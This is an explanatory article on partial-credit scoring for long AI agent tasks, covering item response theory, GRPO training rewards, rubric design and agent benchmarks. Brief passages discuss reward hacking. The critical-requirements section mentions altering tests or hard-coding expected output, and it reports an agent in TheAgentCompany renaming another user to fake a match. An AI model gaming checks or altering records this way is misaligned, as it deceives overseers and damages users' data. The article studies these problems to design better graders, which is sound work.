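# Partial Credit Scoring for Long AI Tasks: Test Models, Rubrics and Training Rewards

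## Partial credit, test models and training rewards: the basics

Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for work that is partly right or partly finished. Examiners have long given it, and since the 1960s psychometricians, who apply statistics to testing, have built probability models of such scores. In AI, an agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, running commands and reading their output. It may do most of a task and then fail, so the people who train it also have to decide how much credit an incomplete attempt deserves.

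### What a right-or-wrong mark loses

The College Board runs the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Its *AP Statistics 2017 Scoring Guidelines* (2017) include a three-part question. The grader marks each part essentially correct, partially correct or incorrect, then combines the three marks into a score from 0 to 4. Three essentially correct parts earn a 4, and two plus a partially correct part earn a 3. An answer earns a 2 if it has two essentially correct parts and an incorrect one, one essentially correct part and one or two partially correct ones, or three partially correct parts. One essentially correct part alone earns a 1, and so do two partially correct parts. The *AP Statistics 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025) keep the same three grades for parts.

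Three parts with three possible grades each make 27 patterns. If only a 4 counted as right, 26 of them would get the same mark, so a student who slipped once in the last part would score the same as one who wrote nothing. The scale from 0 to 4 keeps much more of the information, but by no means all of it, since 13 of the 27 patterns get a 2.

In *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, Samejima (1969) brought graded marks into test theory to get more information about the test taker from the same questions. Samejima also objected to adding up marks too early. Ten right-or-wrong questions have 1,024 possible answer patterns but only 11 possible totals, so Samejima estimated ability from the whole pattern.

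Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, catalogues 84 benchmarks and finds that right-or-wrong scoring is still the most common kind. On SWE-bench, for instance, an agent either resolves a real issue in a software project or fails. Partial-credit scores carry more information, the chapter notes, but the models that psychometricians built for ordered scores are less common in AI work.

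### A curve for each question

Those models belong to item response theory (IRT), which *Module 35 Polytomous IRT Models I* (2025), a teaching text from the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes as a widely adopted framework for building and scaling educational tests. An item is anything that gets a mark of its own, such as an exam question or a task for an agent. An IRT model gives the probability of each possible mark from the properties of the item and the ability of the test taker, which nobody observes directly. For right-or-wrong marks a standard choice is the two-parameter logistic model:

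P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a pass and θ (theta) is ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which P is one half, because the exponent is zero when θ equals b. The discrimination a sets how sharply P rises around that point.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. On a fairly hard item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, an average test taker, at θ = 0, passes with probability 1/(1 + e^1.5), which is 0.18. The probability is 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.82 at θ = 2. If the discrimination is lowered to 0.5 and the difficulty stays the same, these probabilities become 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that weighting each pass by the item's discrimination gives a total that holds all the evidence about ability. A plain count of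 passes does as well only if every item has the same discrimination, a special case known as the Rasch model.

To get from one item to a whole test, IRT also assumes local independence, which means that marks on different items are unrelated among test takers of the same ability. The probabilities of sets of marks are then "simple products of the separate probabilities", as Samejima puts it. For example, the average test taker above would pass both the steep and the flat item with probability 0.18 × 0.38, or about 0.07. Across a whole class, the two marks will still be correlated because able students tend to pass both items, but the assumption is that ability explains all of this correlation. It fails when items share something else, such as a reading passage, because a student who misreads the passage may lose the marks on all five questions about it.

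P is easier to estimate for AI systems than for people. A person can attempt each question essentially once, because memory and fatigue spoil a second attempt, so P has to be inferred with a test model. A language model that keeps no memory between attempts can start the same task afresh as many times as the budget allows, and the share of passes estimates P directly, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out. The most common way of training on rewards also relies on repeated attempts at the same task.

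### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for example whether a program passes its tests. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the typical arrangement as a reward of zero at every intermediate step and a single number at the end.

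A raw reward is hard to interpret, since half marks may be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than some baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization, learns the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics, got rid of the second network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, and the other attempts serve as the yardstick. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

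A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight succeed and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of what the policy wrote in the two successes and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the six failures, with limits on how much one update can change them. With 64 attempts per question, this kind of training raised the *DeepSeekMath* model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Yang and colleagues report that methods without a second network have since become the default for language models.

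With an outcome reward, the formula gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so if a run has an excellent diagnosis but a botched ending, training discourages the diagnosis along with the ending. The formula also subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the spread, so only the relative spacing of scores within the group matters, not whether they are marked out of 4 or 100.

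### A pipeline to repair

For example, an agent might have to repair a failing data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects and transforms data. The job has four steps in a fixed order: reproduce the fault, find its cause, write a fix, and pass all the tests. In this example, the current policy completes the steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. One point per finished step gives a score from 0 to 4.

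| Score | Where the run ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not reproduce the fault | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Reproduces it, does not find the cause | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Finds the cause, writes no fix | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Writes a fix that fails some tests | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.054 |
| 4 | Passes all tests | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.216 |

The agent passes each step in at least half of the runs that reach it, yet barely more than a fifth of all runs succeed. The most common score is 1, which suggests that runs fail most often at the search for the cause. The success rate alone would not reveal this. An agent that reproduced the fault in only 30% of runs, and then passed each later step 90% of the time, would also succeed in about 22% of runs, but it would need quite different training. A score of 3 is rarer than a score of 4 because few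 runs get as far as a fix, and most of those go on to pass.

The pipeline also violates local independence almost as badly as possible. Across all runs, the agent completes the four steps at rates of 0.90, 0.54, 0.27 and 0.216. Treating the steps as separate exam questions and multiplying these rates would predict a 2.8% chance of completing all four, but the true rate is 21.6%. A run that never finds the cause cannot go on to fix it, and no single ability score can account for that dependence. Psychometricians have models for ordered scores (graded response, partial credit and sequential models) that treat the whole task as one item scored from 0 to 4.

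### When an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal

Suppose the trainer ignores the points and gives a reward of 1 to a pipeline that passes every test and 0 to any other. Each rollout fails with probability 0.784, so all eight in a group fail with probability 0.784^8, or 14%. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed, but the chance of that here is about five in a million. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the general probability that a group yields no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success probability and G is the number of rollouts.

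Losing 14% of groups is tolerable, but at a success rate of 2% the figure is 85%, and long tasks easily have success rates that low. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) considers a chain in which every step must succeed, so the success rate is the per-step probability raised to the number of steps. With twenty steps at 82% each, the success rate is about 2%. At that rate, a policy needs nearly seven groups of eight, on average, to get one that contains a success. It learns nothing from the wrong answers in the other groups, because the update depends on the spread of rewards inside a group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups of failures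 as the central case because a policy that always fails has not yet produced anything worth reinforcing, while one that always succeeds has little left to learn from the task.

Learning is uneven when the first success arrives. If only one of n rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of √(n − 1). In a group of eight, that is 2.65, against −0.38 for each failure. What the policy learns from a hard task then depends on whether one run happened to succeed, which *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) calls "a coin flip".

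*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that outcome rewards alone can suffice for long interactive tasks if the agent makes more attempts, which is a serious alternative to partial credit. In its experiments on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate several simulated apps, each update used 32 rollouts for each of 90 tasks, or 2,880 in all. But at a 2% success rate, a group of 32 rollouts still has no success 52% of the time, and it takes about 96 rollouts to bring that down to the original pipeline's 14%. Liu and colleagues show that the group size needed grows in proportion to 1/p as the success rate p shrinks, and each rollout of a long task may take a lot of compute.

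Trainers can also choose their tasks. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes that a group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is one half. At that rate, a group of eight is mixed 99% of the time. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reviews other methods, which use more samples on hard tasks, discard groups whose scores are all the same, or revise failed answers using a known solution.

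Partial credit addresses the problem by changing the reward. Suppose eight runs at the pipeline all fail after completing 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 steps. An all-or-nothing reward gives every run an advantage of zero. With one point per step, the mean score is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantages range from −1.73 for the run that never reproduced the fault to +1.73 for the run that wrote a fix. Applying a result from Liu and colleagues to the pipeline's probabilities gives a chance of about 0.2% that eight failed runs all stop at the same score, so some spread is almost certain. This depends on runs failing at different steps. If every run reproduced the fault but none ever found the cause, all eight would score 1 and their advantages would again be zero.

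The three runs that scored 2 found the cause but wrote no fix, so the pipeline is still broken. Their advantage is nevertheless +0.58, so the update makes runs like them more likely. This may be a stage on the way to a repair, or the agent may be learning to stop at a diagnosis. The formula gives the same advantage in either case. Yang and colleagues note more generally that each component added to a reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit. In such exploitation, called reward hacking, the measured reward goes up while the work gets no better or gets worse.

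The even spacing of the points was also arbitrary. Nothing in the example justifies giving as many points for reproducing a fault as for finding its cause. GRPO uses only the relative spacing of rewards, so this choice determines which failures the policy will imitate. Psychometricians estimate from data how hard each step is and how much passing it reveals about ability. One question is whether their models of partial credit can help decide which intermediate steps should earn a reward, and how much. Nobody designed those models for rewards, which change the agent that earns them, whereas an exam mark is meant to record what a student can do. The second question is therefore what happens to the scores, and to the work behind them, when a policy trains to maximize them.

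## Writing the scoring guide: which steps earn points

The pipeline example had four points but no instructions for awarding them. A grader would soon have to decide whether a correct fix earns its point if the agent never reproduced the fault, and whether an agent that deletes a failing test keeps the points it already has. Examiners settle such questions in a scoring guide before they mark anything, and any statistical model of the marks depends on their decisions.

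### One judgement or many

A holistic mark is one overall judgement of a piece of work, while an analytic mark combines separate judgements of its parts or qualities. An analytic scoring guide is often a rubric, which is a list of requirements. Each requirement is called a criterion, and the decision about whether the work meets it is called a verdict.

*A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (Greatorex, Johnson and Coleman, 2017) compares two instruments that examiners use when they watch someone work. On a global rating scale, the examiner rates broad traits such as time management from 1 to 5, and the same scale serves for many tasks. On a checklist, the examiner ticks the actions that took place, so every task needs its own list. The review illustrates both with invented guides for chairing a meeting. The rating scale has a single line for time management,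 while the checklist has nine items for it and three for expertise. If each tick earned a point, time management would count three times as much as expertise, though nobody had decided that it should. Giving every item equal points therefore weights each topic by the number of items the author split it into.

The invented checklist avoids this by requiring all 27 items for a pass. But a candidate who has a 98% chance of completing each item, independently of the others, passes only 58% of the time.

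In the research that Greatorex and colleagues review, separate verdicts combined by formula have a modest advantage. In a study of fraud detection, a statistical model and an expert system that combined auditors' checklist answers did best. Auditors' unaided overall judgement came next, and auditors who had only the checklist did worst. In employee selection, formulas beat people at combining the evidence in 6 of 13 studies and lost in 3. Separate ratings may also be less independent than they look. When examiners rated surgical students on ten traits, the rating on any one trait predicted the overall grade with 75–80% accuracy, which suggests that many examiners formed one overall impression and applied it to every trait.

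### Levels, lists and how specific to be

In a guide with ordered levels, each score has one meaning. A 2 on the pipeline's scale means that the agent reproduced the fault and found its cause, whereas a 2 on a checklist of the same four steps could mean that it completed any two of them. *The analysis of partial credit scoring* (1988) therefore distinguishes the parameters of ordered levels from the difficulties of sub-items that examiners score separately. Ordered levels suit steps that build on each other, while a checklist suits parts that a candidate can do in any order, such as the sections of a report.

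Criteria can also be too general to separate good work from bad. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had language models judge pairs of answers to health questions. A physician had written the good answer, and a model had written the bad one to fit the criteria of other, randomly chosen questions. Criteria written for the particular question identified the physician's answer more reliably than 37 criteria shared across many questions, or five broad ones such as completeness. With the broader criteria, judges often passed both answers, producing a tie. The test probably exaggerates the benefit of specific criteria, because the bad answers were written to fit other questions. The ties would still matter in training, where equal scores give the model no signal to prefer one answer over the other.

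### Two rules from school examinations

Mark schemes in mathematics and science often include a rule called error carried forward. Suppose a question gives a voltage of 12 volts and a resistance of 4 ohms, and asks for the current and then the power. The current is 12/4 = 3 amperes and the power is 12 × 3 = 36 watts. A candidate who multiplies instead of dividing gets 48 amperes and then correctly works out 12 × 48 = 576 watts. The candidate loses the mark for the current but keeps the marks for the power, because the second calculation is right given the first answer.

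The rule rewards sound method and stops candidates from losing marks repeatedly for one slip. It also brings the marks closer to local independence, since failing one part no longer guarantees failing the next. However, the marker has to rework later answers from the candidate's own figures. Mark schemes commonly limit the rule and may withhold marks when the error makes the rest of the question much easier or leads to an impossible answer, such as a probability above 1.

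A second rule, common in school science, is that when candidates list more answers than the question asks for, each wrong answer cancels a right one. Irrelevant but harmless additions lose no marks. If a question asks for two noble gases, "argon, neon, nitrogen" earns one mark of two, and "argon, neon, nitrogen, oxygen" earns none. Without this rule, someone who knew only that noble gases are elements could get full marks by listing enough elements. A guide for agents needs the rule even more, because a language model can produce such lists with almost no effort.

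### When experts score worse than students

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), medical candidates move through timed stations, many with an actor playing the patient. Examiners often score candidates on a checklist of the questions and examinations that the case requires. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges and colleagues had 14 students on clinical placements, 14 family-practice residents and 14 family physicians each interview two simulated patients for 15 minutes. Examiners scored every interview on a yes-or-no checklist and on global scales. The family physicians, the most experienced group, scored significantly higher than the other two groups on the global scales but significantly lower on the checklists.

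One explanation is that experts ask fewer, better-chosen questions. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, coded every utterance in videotaped interviews by groups of the same three kinds and sizes. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the experts'. Experts used more of their remaining utterances to express empathy, give information and summarize, which earn no points on a list of questions. But when the researchers plotted the utterances over time, only summary statements differed significantly between the groups, so this is weak evidence for the explanation.

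Better evidence comes from shortening the lists. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) scored 155 final-year students on six cases with checklists of about 20 items, then rescored them using only the items that helped decide between competing diagnoses. The average item on the short lists separated strong students from weak ones better (0.42 against 0.28), and the actors filled them in more accurately. The researchers think this is because students can perform thoroughness items without thinking. The generalizability of the scores improved only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.533.

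The 1999 result may also be a special case, since both of its stations were in psychiatry. Wood and Pugh examined 27 stations from three sittings of a test for internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings rose without checklist scores at only one. This weakens the general claim, though the study compared residents with each other, and the most striking reversal in 1999 was between residents and practising physicians. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, also found that a checklist distinguished levels of expertise. The researchers suggest this may be because the checklist's items had five grades instead of yes or no.

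These results suggest that choosing the right items matters more than using a checklist. That choice is hard even for specialists. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* (Frank, 2006) notes that doctors often disagree about what to include and how to weight it. If a rubric rewards opening every log file, an agent that goes straight to the faulty line could lose points in the same way as the physicians.

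### Grading a simulated patient

The closest human counterpart to grading an agent's run is grading the computer-based case simulations in Step 3 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The candidate orders tests and treatments and moves a simulated clock forward, and the patient's condition changes. USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022), a video for candidates, distinguishes the real time allowed for a case from the simulated time that passes within it.

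No fixed list of steps can cover such a record, because candidates can order a huge range of things in any sequence. In the scoring method that the National Board of Medical Examiners developed in the 1990s, experts sorted the possible actions for each case. Useful actions raised the score according to their importance, unnecessary or dangerous ones lowered it according to their risk, and neutral ones had no effect. The score also depended on whether the candidate took the essential actions early enough in simulated time. To set the weights, the developers had clinicians rate complete records and then fitted a formula to predict those ratings.

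The neutral category solves part of the checklist problem. A harmless extra test neither earns nor loses points, so candidates can be cautious without being penalized but can't raise their scores by padding. Timing matters for agents as well, although it may be better measured in steps or irreversible actions than in minutes. For example, backing up a database is useful before a risky change and nearly worthless after it.

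Other medical simulators use variations on this scheme. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, students mark each finding as raising or lowering the probability of a diagnosis. They earn a point for each required link, get nothing for a neutral one and lose half a point for a wrong one. They also lose points for inappropriate tests, which discourages them from ordering everything. In *The Need for Trauma Management Training and Evaluation on a Prehospital Setting*, experts gave each of 66 simulated emergencies one holistic score from 0 to 10, using records of what the trainee did, when, and how the patient's vital signs responded. A holistic score can credit a sequence of actions that nobody listed in advance.

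Some actions matter so much that points earned elsewhere should not make up for missing them. To pass the oral examination in *Clinical Decision-Making Case*, a resident must score at least 19 of 25 points and miss no critical action. A resident who scores 24 still fails if the lost point was for a critical action.

Subtracting points is a weaker protection. The usual formula for AI rubrics, as given in *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), adds the points for all satisfied criteria, including negative ones, and divides by the total positive points available. The paper's example is a patient with a penicillin allergy. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending an antibiotic, 3 for explaining the dose and 2 for saying when to see a doctor, and deducts 6 for recommending amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, without a warning. An answer that does all four scores (10 − 6)/10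 = 0.4. This dangerous answer scores higher than one that only tells the patient when to see a doctor, which gets 0.2. If the rubric treated the warning as a critical requirement, the dangerous answer would score 0.

Dhole and colleagues argue that weighted lists also handle prerequisites and alternatives badly, and they propose turning rubrics into short programs with branches. They compared nine program variants with a judge, a language model that applied the plain criteria. On two benchmarks, the best variant picked the better of two answers more often than the judge did (0.91 against 0.76, and 0.75 against 0.62). On medical questions, both did barely better than guessing (0.53 against 0.52). The comparison doesn't show how much the branches themselves helped, because the programs also replaced the judge.

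### How AI benchmarks award points

Designers of agent benchmarks have made several of these choices in different ways. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software firm with 175 office tasks. Each task has checkpoints, which are milestones: intermediate states that a grader can check. The score is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

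In one task, the agent must tidy up a project's schedule and write a report on it. It moves the unfinished issues (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It downloads the code but fails to measure how much of it the tests cover (1 of 2), and never shares the report (0 of 2) or revises it after feedback (0 of 1). With 4 of 8 points and no completion bonus, it scores 0.25.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) would score the same run differently. The benchmark has 300 tasks on 20 web applications, and its partial score is the share of a task's criteria that the agent meets, with equal weights and no half marks. If each of the five checkpoints above became one criterion, the run would meet two of them and score 0.40. The two rules differ more at the end of a task. In *TheAgentCompany*, a run with 7 of 8 points scores 0.44, and the last point raises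 it to 1. Under the equal-weight rule, a run that has met four of five criteria already scores 0.80, so meeting the last one adds only 0.20. The completion bonus in *TheAgentCompany* therefore rewards a policy much more for finishing.

Kerboua and colleagues also link criteria by prerequisites. An agent that fails one criterion automatically fails all that depend on it, which is the opposite of error carried forward. This rule stops an agent from earning points for a polished message about the wrong customer, but one wrong verdict early in the chain can remove several later points. To reduce such mistakes, the benchmark checks most criteria with up to three graders in turn: a check of the website's stored data, a search for patterns in the agent's actions, and then a judge. If one grader finds the criterion unmet, the next can still pass it, so an unexpected but correct solution can count.

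Partial scores can change how agents compare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 6.1 Sol, fully completed 62.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 75.0%, which means that its failed runs met about a third of their criteria on average. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed the same share but had a partial score of 73.5%. OpenCode, running Kimi 3.1 Pro, completed slightly fewer tasks (60.7%) but had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Code, at 73.8%. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores tasks from 0 to 10 and counts 60% or more as a pass, so a task can pass with missing work that would make it fail in *WebArena-Pro*.

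For larger tasks, a rubric can be organized as a tree, so that a part's weight doesn't depend on how many requirements it is split into. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric branches from its main contributions down to requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes, with 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. A judge passes or fails each requirement, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has a main result with weight 2 and a minor one with weight 1, and the rubric splits the main result into four equal requirements and the minor one into ten. A submission that meets only the ten minor requirements scores 33%, whereas counting all 14 requirements equally would give it 71%.

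The weights in *PaperBench* reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, not necessarily how hard it is to meet. The points in *TheAgentCompany* are also meant to reflect importance, but they do so less consistently. In a task to set up a database, building the program earns 3 of the 6 points because it involves an awkward workaround. Importance is the better basis for points because a test model can estimate difficulty from results, while the guide's author has to judge importance.

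Starace and colleagues gave points for code that looks correct and code that runs, as well as for matching the original paper's results. Matching the results would be enough to prove a replication, but a rubric that scored only results would give most attempts nothing. Scoring the code alone would be cheaper, but one model's scores on a code-only version correlated at just 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark. The graders gave 10 of 646 runs a score of 0 because the agents had used forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code.

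Mathematical proofs have a longer tradition of partial marks. The International Mathematical Olympiad marks each problem from 0 to 7, and benchmarks of AI proofs have adopted the scale. A complete proof with a small gap usually loses a point or two, while useful progress without a proof usually earns only a few, so the largest difference in points is between partial progress and a nearly complete proof. The mark scheme lists partial results for the approaches its writers know, but a correct proof by another method still gets 7. A candidate who tries two approaches normally gets the points for the better one, not the sum.

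### A guide for the pipeline

The pipeline's steps build on each other, so ordered levels suit it better than a checklist. Each level describes a state that a grader can verify, and the agent can use any method to reach it.

| Score | What the run achieves | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the results below, or a breach of a critical requirement | Compares the tests and source data with the originals |
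| 1 | Shows the fault, with a command that fails or a log entry that pins it down | Reruns the command or finds the entry |
| 2 | Names the true cause in its final report, and no other | Compares the report with the known cause |
| 3 | Makes the failing case produce correct output, though other tests fail | Applies the change to a fresh copy and compares the output |
| 4 | Passes all tests | Runs the original tests on a fresh copy |

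A run gets the highest level it reaches, even if it skipped a lower one. Under the critical requirements, the agent must not alter the tests, damage the source data or hard-code the expected output. Agents do take such shortcuts. In *TheAgentCompany*, one agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to contact, so it renamed another user to match.

Suppose the guide's author expects an agent to rerun the pipeline, trace the crash to the program that reads dates, and correct that program. One agent instead reads the version history and notices that a library update changed the default date format. It restores the older library, and every test passes, although the agent never reproduced the crash or touched the date-reading program. The agent gets 4 under this guide, but a guide that stopped counting at the first missing step would give it 0, the same as a run that did nothing. Xu and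 colleagues have a similar safeguard, which restores full credit when sound work lost marks because a grader misjudged an intermediate step.

The examination rules settle two other cases. In the first, an agent reproduces the fault and then reports five possible causes, one of them right. It stays at 1 under the rule against listing, though it may investigate any number of causes along the way because only the final report counts. In the second, an agent blames the network and competently adds code to retry failed connections, which does not help. Error carried forward would credit the repair as correct given the diagnosis, but the guide leaves this run at 1 too. Otherwise, an agent could choose whichever cause was easiest to fix, and mark schemes also limit the rule in this situation.

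No author will think of every route in advance. Before using the guide, the author can test several different agents on the task and read every run that passed the tests but missed a lower level of the guide. Each of those runs contains either a valid route that the guide should allow or a shortcut that it should forbid.

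## Choosing a model for scores given in steps

Once every run at the pipeline has been scored from 0 to 4 using a guide, a model must relate those scores to ability. The logistic curve for right-or-wrong marks covers only two outcomes, so a model for five scores needs several such curves, each comparing one group of scores with another. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, sorts the standard models by how they form these groups.

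Out of 1,000 runs, the current policy would score 0 in 100, 1 in 360, 2 in 270, 3 in 54 and 4 in 216. How hard is it to get a 3, which takes a fix that works on the failing case? The standard models count successes and failures differently:

| Model | Successes | Failures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 270 runs that score 3 or 4 | 730 runs that score 0, 1 or 2 | ln(730/270) = 0.99 |
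| Partial credit | 54 runs that score exactly 3 | 270 runs that score exactly 2 | ln(270/54) = 1.61 |
| Sequential | 270 runs that score 3 or 4 | 270 runs that score exactly 2 | ln(270/270) = 0 |

The difficulties are on a scale where the current policy is at θ = 0 and the discrimination is 1. A difficulty of 0 gives this policy even odds, and the odds fall as difficulty rises. In the formulas below, X is the score, k is a score of 1 or more, and F(z) is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

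### The graded response model

The model that Samejima published in 1969 describes the probability of reaching at least a given score:

P(X ≥ k) = F(a(θ − b_k))

The threshold b_k is the ability at which a run has an even chance of scoring k or more. The probability of scoring exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring curves, P(X ≥ k) − P(X ≥ k + 1). This difference would be negative if a higher score had a lower threshold, so the thresholds must increase with k, as the pipeline's do (−2.20, −0.16, 0.99 and 1.29). All the curves for one item also share the same discrimination a, because curves of different steepness would cross and make the difference negative at some abilities.

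Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, derives the model by assuming that each attempt has a quality, equal to the test taker's ability plus random noise. Thresholds divide the quality scale into bands, and the score is the band that contains the attempt's quality. None of this depends on how the work was produced, so the model suits a grader who judges the quality of a finished product.

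Samejima wanted graded marks for problems that take long, careful reasoning, because a test has room for only a few of them. But Samejima restricted the model to homogeneous reasoning, where much the same kind of thinking is used from start to finish. Problems made up of a sequence of different subprocesses might need a different discrimination for each one, and Samejima left them for later. A software repair that requires diagnosis, then coding, then testing looks more like this second kind of problem.

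In Samejima's own data, weak students earned partial marks on one item far more often than the model predicted. The item was one of two puzzles in a reasoning test for 883 junior high school students near Tokyo. In both puzzles, letters stood for digits, and students got 1 for working out the first letters and 2 for the full solution. The model fitted the other puzzle well. On this one, 17 of the students who had solved just two of 12 other items scored 1, although the model predicted fewer than two. Samejima suggested that the reasoning in this puzzle was more varied. Samejima also thought students were likely to start it by trial and error, so luck may have played a part too. A milestone that an agent can reach by luck would distort the scores in the same way.

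### The partial credit model

Masters introduced the partial credit model in 1982, building on a model for rating scales by Andrich. It describes the odds between two neighbouring scores:

log[P(X = k) / P(X = k − 1)] = θ − δ_k

A run is equally likely to score k and k − 1 when θ equals δ_k. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of the higher score by e, or about 2.72, in every neighbouring pair. Chaining the pairs together gives the probability of a single score:

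P(X = k) = exp(kθ − δ_1 − … − δ_k) / D

D is the sum of the numerators for all the scores, with a numerator of 1 for a score of 0. Every δ appears in D, so changing one changes the probability of every score. The pipeline's values are −1.28, 0.29, 1.61 and −1.39.

The original model gives every item the same discrimination. *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (Muraki, 1992) lets it vary from item to item, so the right-hand side becomes a(θ − δ_k). Lowering a flattens the curves for all the scores but doesn't move the points where neighbouring curves cross. Muraki fitted both versions to the answers of 3,679 eighth-grade students to 16 mathematics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme. Separate discriminations lowered the measure of misfit (minus twice the log likelihood) by 940. If the items had been equally discriminating, the extra parameters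 would have lowered it by only about 16. This is strong evidence against equal discriminations, but weaker evidence about how to model partial credit, because 12 of the 16 items were marked right or wrong.

### The sequential model

The sequential model describes the probability of passing the next step, given that the run has passed all the earlier ones:

P(X ≥ k | X ≥ k − 1) = F(θ − β_k)

Multiplying these step probabilities gives the probability of each score, as in the original pipeline example. The step difficulties β are −2.20 for reproducing the fault, −0.41 for finding its cause, 0 for writing a fix and −1.39 for passing the tests.

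These difficulties don't have to increase from one step to the next. Tutz's example is (√49 − 9)³, which takes three steps: √49 = 7, then 7 − 9 = −2, then (−2)³ = −8. The subtraction is easier than the square root, but the test taker has to find the root first.

Molenaar considered a first version of the model in 1983, and Tutz (1990) generalized it in *Sequential Item Response Models with an Ordered Response*. De Vries, and later Verhelst, Glas and de Vries, independently developed the logistic version. They imagined a test in which a person receives each sub-question only after answering the previous one correctly. A step that a run never reaches then counts as an unasked question, not a failure. This removes the problem that made the pipeline's steps look strongly dependent when each counted as a separate exam question.

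When agents differ in ability, raw pass rates for each step can't replace the sequential model. They make late steps look easier than they are, because weaker agents' runs more often fail before reaching those steps. Suppose two agents, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, attempt the pipeline equally often. Almost nine in ten of the runs that reach the tests come from the stronger agent. The raw pass rate at the tests is therefore 88%, while the average of the two agents' own rates, 60% and 92%, is 76%. The sequential model corrects for this by estimating ability and step difficulty together.

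The model uses one ability for every step, so it can't describe an agent that diagnoses well but codes badly. It also requires the steps to be done in a fixed order. *On measurement properties of continuation ratio models* (2000) gives the other two kinds of model as the candidates when test takers can do the steps in a different order.

### Similar predictions, different meanings

All three models reproduce the current policy's scores exactly, because each has four parameters for this purpose. They could differ in their predictions for a better policy. Suppose ability rises until half of all runs succeed:

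| Score | Current policy | Graded response | Partial credit | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 22% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three models' predictions for any given score differ by at most about four percentage points, so telling the models apart on this task would take hundreds of runs. The graded response and sequential models become identical if an extreme-value curve replaces the logistic one. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model describes how the agent earned its score. Any of the three could be used to predict scores, but the choice matters for finding out which step is hard.

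### Are the parameters step difficulties?

Masters originally explained the partial credit model with steps. One example was √(9.0/0.3 − 5), where a person divides to get 30, subtracts to get 25 and takes the root to get 5. Masters wrote that the difficulty of the third step governs how likely a person is to complete it after reaching level 2. Molenaar objected in 1983 that the model doesn't justify this reading.

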